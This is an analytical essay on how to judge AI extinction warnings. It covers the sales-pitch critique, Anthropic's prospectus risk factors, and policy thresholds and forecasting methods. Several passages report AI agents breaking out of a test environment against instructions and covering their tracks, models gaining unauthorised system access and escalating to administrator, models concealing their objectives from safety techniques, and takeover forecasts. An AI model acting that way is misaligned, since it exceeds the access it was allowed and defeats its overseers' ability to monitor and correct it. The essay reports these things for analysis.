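Extra time would reduce the danger only if people used it to make AI safer, and a crash could make that harder. Todd points out that many people who donate to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI companies. Since other shares would probably fall at the same time, some donors could lose half their money. The public might also see people who warned about AI as alarmists who fell for the hype, and politicians would feel less urgency about new laws.

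Leicht thinks a crash would endanger AI policy more than AI progress. Experts on advanced AI have built their reputations by correctly predicting that it would progress faster than others expected. To persuade politicians, they have often cited the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures. If the investments collapse, opponents will say that the experts were wrong about everything. Leicht expects safety rules to suffer because they already lack firm support on either side of politics. Many on the right dislike regulation, and many on the left doubt that AI is advancing as quickly as Silicon Valley claims. Government support for AI companies would also lose credibility, and populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive.

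Todd and Leicht disagree about how to prepare for a crash. Todd recommends warning publicly that AI shares could crash and being more careful about promoting what AI will do in the short term. Leicht thinks it is too late for that, because sceptics will treat any new caution as proof that the collapse is coming. After a crash, Leicht would have the most exposed advocates keep quiet for a while, since explaining that they had only predicted a technical trend would sound like an excuse.

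Leicht may be right about how such explanations sound, but if the people who understand the difference between a share price and a capability say nothing, politicians will mostly hear from those who treat them as the same thing. Advocates who have relied on test results can keep citing them after a crash, provided the models still pass. A crash would be much harder to explain for advocates who have told politicians that a trillion-dollar valuation proves how powerful AI is, because they would have to say why a lower valuation doesn't prove that AI is less powerful.

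## Company warnings and the charge that they are a sales pitch

Many of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction work for companies whose shares would fall in a market crash, and critics argue that the warnings are good for business. The argument gained attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and, according to Fortune (2026), of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at more than 10%.

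### How a warning could sell a product

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Seymour thinks the danger also gives them an excuse to continue, since conscientious people had better build such a technology before somebody worse does. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) adds that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) summarizes the customer's reasoning: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

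Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes an earlier version of the charge from the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company needn't worry about scaring off customers if it is selling fearsome power. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* complains that companies like Anthropic issue warnings "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". That sequence is weak evidence that the warnings brought in the money, which could have come in spite of them.

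Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Techdirt's example is the alarm about disinformation on Facebook. People who blamed that disinformation for Donald Trump's election in 2016 were also supporting Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers, who want a platform that can change minds. They repeated the company's boast without checking it, and may have gained nothing themselves. Seymour makes a different accusation by applying the word to the industry's own warnings.

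The line about emails is a bad argument, because dangerous capability doesn't imply usefulness. A developer can have an alarming hacking model and an unreliable chatbot, as Claude's wrong answers about voting showed. The line could still work as advertising, but Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use it on ordinary customers. Serazio examined more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Serazio also describes adverts for help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Talk of extinction is more likely to sell shares than subscriptions, if it sells anything, and even the investors and analysts who spoke to Peck paid it little attention.

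Whether a warning could work as a sales pitch also depends on what it is about. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and complains that AI companies regularly say this kind of thing. Warnings about what a model can do may make the product more attractive, since a model that can find weaknesses in software is valuable to the people who have to fix them. Warnings that a model hides its objectives or resists being switched off are more like Ford's, because customers don't want those traits any more than they want a truck that catches fire.

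### What a motive does to testimony

If a speaker gains from a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it. But the claim may still be true, and rejecting it because of the speaker's motive is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence. People who sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk, and crime figures are a better guide to how common it is than the sellers' leaflets or motives.

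Marx asks readers to take the industry's warnings "with some caution", and Serazio accepts that the risks can be real even if the warnings are advertising. Neither statement commits the fallacy. Seymour came closer to it in a social media post that Phillips quotes in Jacobin. The post called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the industry had been making such claims for more than a decade "as a PR game".

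Likelihood ratios show how much weight a warning loses. Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and then hears a warning.

| Speaker | Probability of a warning if the risk is serious | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a serious risk after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
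| Neither gains nor loses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Would warn in any case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, the warning provides no evidence either way, so the listener's estimate stays at 20%. A warning would count against the danger only if companies warned more often when the danger was small. Serazio hints at this when he says that the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. The charge would be supported if the companies with the weakest models or the worst finances made the most alarming statements. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern well, since its margins are far better than OpenAI's.

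A record of false alarms is a better reason to doubt a warning than the speaker's motive for giving it. Phillips, who takes the danger seriously, lists several false alarms, including overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the fear that a particle accelerator would create black holes that swallowed the earth. Phillips replies that past false alarms don't rule out a real danger, just as the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach that there are no wolves. The list is also less reassuring because it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would survive to record it.

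Seymour also argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that the people who warn equivocate on the word "goal". Seymour says a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, meaning that its behaviour follows a regular pattern, but the warnings treat a goal as an inner cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a fair objection to careless talk, but the danger depends on what a system does, and a thermostat turns on the boiler without having an inner life. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face broke out of a closed test environment against explicit instructions and tried to cover their tracks, whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour would need to show that such behaviour can't extend to longer and more harmful plans.

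### What Anthropic told investors

Companies make some of their statements under the threat of lawsuits. When Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, it had to list the risks to investors. The list takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is a poor measure of danger, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and few people think its machines threaten human survival.

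Most of the attention went to one sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", by its own people and by outsiders, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic was reporting a concern and gave no probability. Journalists mostly left out the phrase "concerns have been raised". Mills writes that the company warned that AI could pose such risks, and ABC News' subheading begins "Anthropic says its products could pose".

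"Risk" also has a narrower meaning in a prospectus, where a risk factor is anything that could make the shares worth less. Anthropic therefore presents even dangers to the public as threats to its business. It warns, for example, that its models may develop too fast for its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention or "reputational harm".

Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are more informative:

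- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports, the company says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".
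- Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons.
- People have already got past its safeguards, which it calls incomplete.

### Why companies list every danger

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document that registers a company's shares contains a false statement or leaves out something important. The law firm Bracewell (2023) explains that they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the document. Leaving out a warning that would have taken a few lines of text could cost a company billions after a disaster.

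Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, analysed the wording of share prospectuses and found that strong disclosure protects companies against every kind of lawsuit they studied. Selling the shares cheaply also helps, but it protects only against Section 11 suits and means the company raises less money.

Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thinks companies disclose too many risks. He said that risk-averse lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025). In February 2026 he suggested that companies could concentrate on their distinctive risks if they didn't have to list nearly everything for fear of lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*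 (2026). Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes two possible reforms: a public list of common hazards that companies could simply refer to, and legal protection for some omissions. Under such rules, any warning a company still chose to write would be more informative.

Every company that sells shares has this reason to over-disclose, so it can't fully explain why Anthropic, as Mills reports, is the first in modern history to go to such extremes. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger had published an estimate too. If the filing had left the subject out, a lawyer for disappointed investors could have quoted both of them. Because their statements gave the company a legal reason to include the subject, the filing doesn't independently confirm them.

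### The motive to play the danger down

Mowshowitz thinks the filing is too mild. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats the problem of making models behave as intended as an ordinary business matter. The company wants credit for a great mission but also wants to sound as normal as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. The sentence about "concerns" fits this reading. So does the contrast with Amodei's warning in September, which Ortutay reports, that within six to twelve months an AI system directing many agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet. (Mowshowitz has long considered AI an extinction risk, and would probably find most corporate documents too calm.)

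Shareholders want a powerful product, but they also want the government not to shut the company down. When Coxon's resignation threatened to overshadow the share sale, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If talk of extinction simply raised the company's value, Anthropic would have had little reason to reassure anybody.

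Alarm also creates political problems for AI companies. Shortly after the news of the Hugging Face hack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI research. A supporter of the sales-pitch charge could reply that companies expect much milder rules, which they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

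Financial motives can lead companies to overstate or understate the danger, so we can't correct for them by assuming that the danger is smaller than companies say. Anyone who ignores Anthropic's warnings because it has shares to sell should also ignore its praise of its own safeguards.

### Evidence that depends less on trust

A statement is more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic a few weeks before the company filed to go public. How much Coxon sacrificed depends partly on whether Coxon kept any shares, which would gain value if warnings did impress investors. Hubinger made a similar claim without giving up a job, and Seymour describes that statement as officially approved, so Hubinger probably sacrificed much less.

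But a sacrifice is only evidence that the speaker is sincere, and Seymour already accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a company whose founders worried about AI probably attracts employees who worry about it too. The sacrifice also has to be connected to the claim. After Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. This suggests that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle, but it is not evidence about the risk of extinction. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general sale was more relevant, although it also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity.

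People outside the companies have less to gain from warning about AI. Chow and colleagues cite a 10% estimate from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, but that question was about a catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI. When the question covered extinction or a similarly severe outcome from advances in AI generally, the typical answer was 5%, according to Fortune (2026). The broader question includes catastrophes from loss of control, so its probability can't be lower. The survey is therefore better evidence that concern was widespread among researchers than of the actual probability.

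The sales-pitch charge also applies less directly to two speakers at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton said superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). More than three years before Anthropic's share sale, Christiano had discussed the subject with other researchers in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk that invited objections.

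Christiano and Hinton have both had ties to the AI industry. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and was later a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, but he was also an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Any shares they still hold would matter more than their past jobs. They could also gain in reputation, since people pay more attention to experts on a problem that seems urgent. But a forecast for the next three years also puts their reputations at risk, because many people will remember it in 2029 if nothing has happened. Independence doesn't make anyone a good forecaster either, as Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists shows.

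The best evidence is a test that outsiders can repeat, because it makes the speaker's motives nearly irrelevant. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview's hacking ability could have been publicity, but after AISI's tests, readers had much less need to rely on the company's word.

Nobody can test claims about extinction this way, but outsiders could test several statements in the filing, such as those about how often models conceal their objectives and how much they help with dangerous biology. They would need access to the models, including unreleased ones, and permission to publish what they find. Companies control both, so even from an outside test the public can end up learning only what the company wants known. This is the problem Naam raises when he complains about the evidence missing from METR's study of Anthropic.

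## How forecasters and policymakers can keep the evidence apart

Laws and contracts often rely on a number that is easy to check as a proxy for what their drafters care about. In AI policy, the proxy often measures a different kind of thing, as when a rule uses revenue to judge danger or computing power to judge capability. Whether this is a mistake depends on the rule's purpose.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible thresholds for AI developers into four groups: facts about the company, such as its number of employees; the cost of making the model, including computing power; the model's test results; and its impact, such as how many people use it. The report's main advice is to match the threshold to the rule's purpose. A rule that spares start-ups can reasonably depend on staff numbers or revenue, while a rule against misuse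 should depend on what the model can do.

### Computing power and business users in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The law therefore uses an input, computing power, as a proxy for what the model can do.

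This proxy has practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to confirm it. Capability tests can be run only once the model exists, and users can be counted only after its release.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take about 7 × 10²⁴ next year, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Act therefore tells the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary. Developers also use more and more computing power when a model answers questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude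 that training compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

The Commission can also put a model in the category by decision, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measures adoption, which makes sense for some dangers. If 10,000 firms rely on a mediocre model, a single fault could disrupt many of them at once. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that the Commission should make an overall assessment that also covers matters such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

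A model can enter the category because of either its capabilities or its impact, and the label is the same either way. Anyone citing the classification as evidence that a model could help somebody build a weapon should first find out which of the two the Commission relied on.

### Revenue in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses both training compute and revenue to determine which rules apply to a developer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must also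 publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

Revenue is a defensible proxy for a company's ability to comply, because a company with $500 million in sales can afford a safety team and lawyers. One stated aim of the law is to avoid burdening smaller companies, and officials are supposed to keep the definition of a large developer up to date so that it covers "well-resourced" ones. Even for this purpose, revenue misses some well-resourced companies, such as a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing. It also identifies others late. If a company's revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, the company doesn't count as large until 2029.

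Revenue is a much worse proxy for danger than computing power. A start-up with little revenue could train a very powerful model and run it on its own computers for a year without owing the state a summary of the risks, even though the risk of losing control of a model inside the company doesn't depend on sales. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill says that it applies to developers of "the most powerful and expensive models" and identifies them by computing power and revenue, but the revenue threshold doesn't help identify powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can make a very influential and potentially risky model, and they advise against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics.

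California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

### Profit as a definition of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used profit as a proxy for AI capability in a contract. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a legal dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum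 profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

For dividing money between investors, this is a sensible test. It roughly marks the point at which the early investors could have received everything they were owed, and a profit is easier to verify than general intelligence. (The reported wording referred to the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have argued about it.)

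The definition is a poor measure of what AI can do, because a company could make high profits without human-level AI or build human-level AI without making high profits. When the definition became public, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, while the company was still making large losses, so a reader who relied on the contract to judge danger would have been wrong to expect nothing alarming for years.

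In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition had not changed, so the panel may have been meant to apply the profit test. The question lost most of its importance in April 2026, when OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

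| Threshold | Kind of quantity | Reasonable use | Misleading use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) or 10²⁶ (California) | Cost of an input to capability | Choosing which models to examine | Ranking models by how dangerous they are |
| 10,000 business users (EU) | Adoption | Estimating how many firms a fault could affect | Judging whether a model could help an attacker |
| $500 million in revenue (California) | Financial | Deciding who can afford to comply | Deciding whose models are safe |
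| $100 billion in profit (Microsoft and OpenAI, as reported) | Financial | Deciding when investors have had their share | Deciding whether AI can match people |

### A procedure in six steps

Forecasters can match their evidence to their question in the same way. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the danger, with a date and a size, so that people can later agree on whether it happened.
2. Name the quantity it mainly depends on, such as the capability of the best model attackers can get, or adoption by employers.
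3. Label each piece of evidence as capability, adoption or financial.
4. If the evidence is of a different kind from the quantity in step 2, write down the bridging premise.
5. Estimate the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.
6. Record in advance what would change the forecast, and by how much.

For example, an adviser might tell a minister that new rules on AI-assisted cyberattacks can wait because a survey shows that only a quarter of American businesses use AI. The risk of, say, an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage before the end of 2028 depends mainly on capability, but the survey measures adoption. The adviser's argument needs the bridging premise that many more businesses would already be using AI models if the models could seriously help attackers.

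Few people would defend the premise once they saw it written down, because businesses don't choose software for its skill at breaking into computers. Suppose the probability of a survey figure around 25% is 0.30 if the models can give serious help and 0.35 if they can't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.86, which would lower a 50% estimate to 46%. One good test of the models on simulated attacks should count for far more. The adviser could still be right that the rules can wait, but would need a different reason, such as evidence that banks and hospitals can already defend themselves.

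The last step is to state in advance which results would be surprising, so that people can't decide what a result means after they have seen it. In January, Patel gave a range for AI laboratories' 2026 revenue and said that a figure outside it would be surprising. Without such a range, believers in rapid progress can present revenue of $85 billion as a triumph, while sceptics present it as a disappointment.

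### An illustrative forecast of office job losses

When a danger depends on several conditions being met in sequence, the forecaster can estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have been met, and multiply the results. Suppose the danger is that by the end of 2032, AI has reduced the number of office jobs in the United States by at least 20%. The probabilities below are made up.

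| Question | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to do most office tasks as well as employees, and more cheaply, by the end of 2029? | Capability | 0.7 |
| If so, will most large employers hand those tasks over to it by the end of 2031? | Adoption | 0.3 |
| If both happen, will at least 20% of office jobs disappear by the end of 2032? | Effect on jobs | 0.5 |

The result is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105, or 10.5%. Two people who both say 10% may have different reasons. One might doubt the technology while the other thinks employers are slow to adopt it, and the table would show this difference.

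Now suppose a court rules that employers are fully liable for any mistake an AI system makes. The forecaster halves the adoption figure to 0.15, and the forecast falls to about 5%. A forecast that a small group will use AI in a serious cyberattack need not change, because employer liability wouldn't deter criminals and the models are as capable as before. The ruling might make a financial crisis more likely, because AI companies that have borrowed heavily would sell less than they had promised their lenders. Describing the ruling as "good news about AI risk" would therefore be accurate only for the first forecast.

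The reason for a change matters as much as its size. If employers were delaying adoption because the models kept making serious errors, the forecaster should lower the capability figure as well. The misuse forecast might also fall a little if the same errors would hinder an attacker.

The calculation also shows that, for this danger, a good study of how firms reorganise would probably be more useful than another benchmark. If the forecaster became certain that AI would be able to do the work, the forecast would rise only from 10.5% to 15%, whereas certainty that employers would adopt it would raise the forecast to 35%.

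To complete the last step of the procedure, the forecaster writes down some possible results and the new figures they would lead to:

| Result to watch for | Figure that changes | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a model meets Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on half of the tasks | Capability, from 0.7 to 0.85 | 12.75% |
| By the end of 2028, 30% of large firms have reorganised their office work around AI | Adoption, from 0.3 to 0.5 | 17.5% |
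| Firms that reorganised early employ as many office workers two years later as before | Effect on jobs, from 0.5 to 0.3 | 6.3% |

A forecaster can check such a list by making sure that if a result would raise the forecast, its absence would lower it. Suppose the first result has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the capability forecast from 0.7 to 0.85. If it doesn't happen, the forecast must fall to 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.7. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast after a success but leave it alone after a failure should have started with a higher one.

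### Surveys that separate the questions

Some researchers already ask about capability and its effects separately. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Respondents first forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, then forecast them again for three scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation or social norms could delay the use of such systems.

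On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. The typical economist also expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of work hours in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario, even though that scenario assumes AI can outdo people at most tasks. The 24% figure is an estimate of adoption given capability, which the chained forecast above requires.

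The design also helps to show why forecasters disagree. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run remained when they compared forecasts for the same level of capability. For example, in the rapid scenario the median economist expected AI to assist with 62% of work hours in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

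This finding has a weakness, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people can agree about 2030 but have very different expectations of what AI will be able to do by 2050. The analysis would treat their disagreement as economic, although it is about capability.

People also find conditional questions hard to answer consistently. Suppose somebody gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and growth above 4% in that scenario a 60% chance. The overall chance of growth above 4% must then be at least 12%, so an answer of 5% would contradict the other two. Karger and colleagues checked for contradictions and invited people to correct them, but when they fitted probability curves to the economists' answers, between 11% and 21% of the results were still incoherent, depending on the question. The survey also took about eight hours on average, and only 147 of the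 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it.

The 14% is the chance respondents gave that a panel of experts would choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the best overall match for 2030. A panel could choose that scenario even if robots were far behind what it describes, so 14% is not the probability that everything in it comes true.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run this survey, also questions experts and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round with separate questions on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of time horizons, the arrival of AGI and AI's impact on society. The median expert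 predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the questions were separate, experts surprised by this result could revise their view of capability without having to change their forecast for society.

The panel's definition of AGI combines capability with availability and price. It requires a system to outperform strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as the people it matches. The price limit makes sense in a forecast about jobs. But a company could run such a system in its laboratory for a year, and by this definition AGI would not exist. The experts' median date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, is therefore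 probably later than the date they would give for the first such system in a laboratory. Anyone worried about loss of control inside a developer needs a forecast question that doesn't require commercial availability.

The research organisation RAND proposes a similar separation in its 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widely adopted products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The review treats technology companies' investment as an indirect signal and warns that it is partly circular. The companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't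 independently confirm those predictions.

According to the review, officials make little use of forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change that chance. The review recommends asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. Karger and colleagues tried this with six policies. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected a retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by one percentage point.

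Conditional forecasting questions need careful wording. Governments are more likely to introduce a job guarantee when unemployment is already high, so a forecast of unemployment "if the government introduces a job guarantee" could be high even if the policy works. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the effect of each policy in isolation, regardless of the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. Pearl's notation expresses this difference between observing a policy and intervening to set it.

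### Why a chain can understate the risk

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to about 11%, and a sceptic can always lower the result by adding another step.

One common cause of this error is estimating the later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, AI progress is strong, and capability, adoption and job losses each have a probability of 0.9. In the other, progress is weak, and each has a probability of 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the probability that all three happen is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. If AI has become capable, we are probably in the first future, so the probabilities of the later steps should be much higher than 0.5.

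The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey made this kind of adjustment, since their forecast for AI-assisted work hours more than doubled in the rapid scenario. In the office example, the 0.3 has to reflect what employers would do with AI that is as good as their staff and cheaper. A forecaster who bases it on how employers use today's models will probably set it too low.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Office jobs could disappear because employers stop hiring in expectation of better AI, or because a few very large firms automate while most don't. Suppose the chance of mass job losses is 5% if AI doesn't become capable enough, and 5% if it does but most large employers don't hand the work over. The first case adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and the second adds 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 2.5%. The full forecast is then about 14% rather than 10.5%. Halving the adoption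 figure would reduce it to about 10%, a smaller fall than the chain alone suggests.

When forecasters multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, it helps to use few steps, list other routes to the same outcome, and estimate the final probability directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 30% and the chain gives 10%, the forecaster has to find out which one is wrong. The direct estimate may be too high, because people tend to overrate vivid stories in which many things have to happen.

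### Evidence that belongs to more than one kind

The three kinds of evidence can't be separated completely. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do it today, and cost depends partly on the market for chips. Investment funds later capabilities, and customers discover abilities that the developers didn't know about.

A forecaster can give one piece of evidence two labels. If a hospital cancels its AI service because of both errors and the price, the errors are evidence about capability and the price is evidence about adoption. The forecaster can then revise both estimates, as long as the size of the capability revision is based on the errors and the size of the adoption revision is based on the price.

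Counting the same evidence several times is a bigger danger. Suppose a bank signs a large contract with an AI company. The contract adds to the AI company's revenue, the bank's employees appear in a survey of AI users, and the AI company's shares rise on the news. A forecaster could easily treat these as three separate signs that the models are good, but all three result from the bank's decision to sign, so together they are only as strong as the bank's reasons for signing.

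The wording of survey questions creates a related problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The RAND review attributes this 69-year gap partly to deployment and partly to the framing of the questions, so the gap is a poor estimate of both the time researchers expect adoption to take and the effect of framing.

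### When officials need one answer

Policymakers need an overall judgement, as well as conditional probabilities, to decide whether to pass a law or how to divide a budget. They should make that judgement after the separate forecasts, because it depends on how bad each outcome would be, which they can't work out from usage figures or share prices.

Suppose that over a year the forecast of mass office job losses falls from 10% to 5%, and the forecast of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack rises from 2% to 4%. A single index of "AI risk" that adds the percentages would fall from 12 to 9, which looks like an improvement. But if a minister thinks such an attack would be ten times as bad as the job losses, the weighted total rises from 30 to 45. Both totals use the same forecasts and differ only in the weights, which the minister can defend in public.

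Often officials don't need a combined figure, because different dangers call for different measures. The RAND review recommends basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, and adjusting policy for workers as effects on the labour market appear. A government can still start a retraining programme after job losses begin, although earlier would be better, but it has to put safeguards against an attack in place before the attack happens. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, so officials should settle both before they discuss policy.

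The review also suggests triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress. One is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks without help. At the pace METR reported in November, the best models could reach two-week projects by the spring of 2027. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can't easily observe this, so officials who want to use that trigger will first have to get the figures from the companies.
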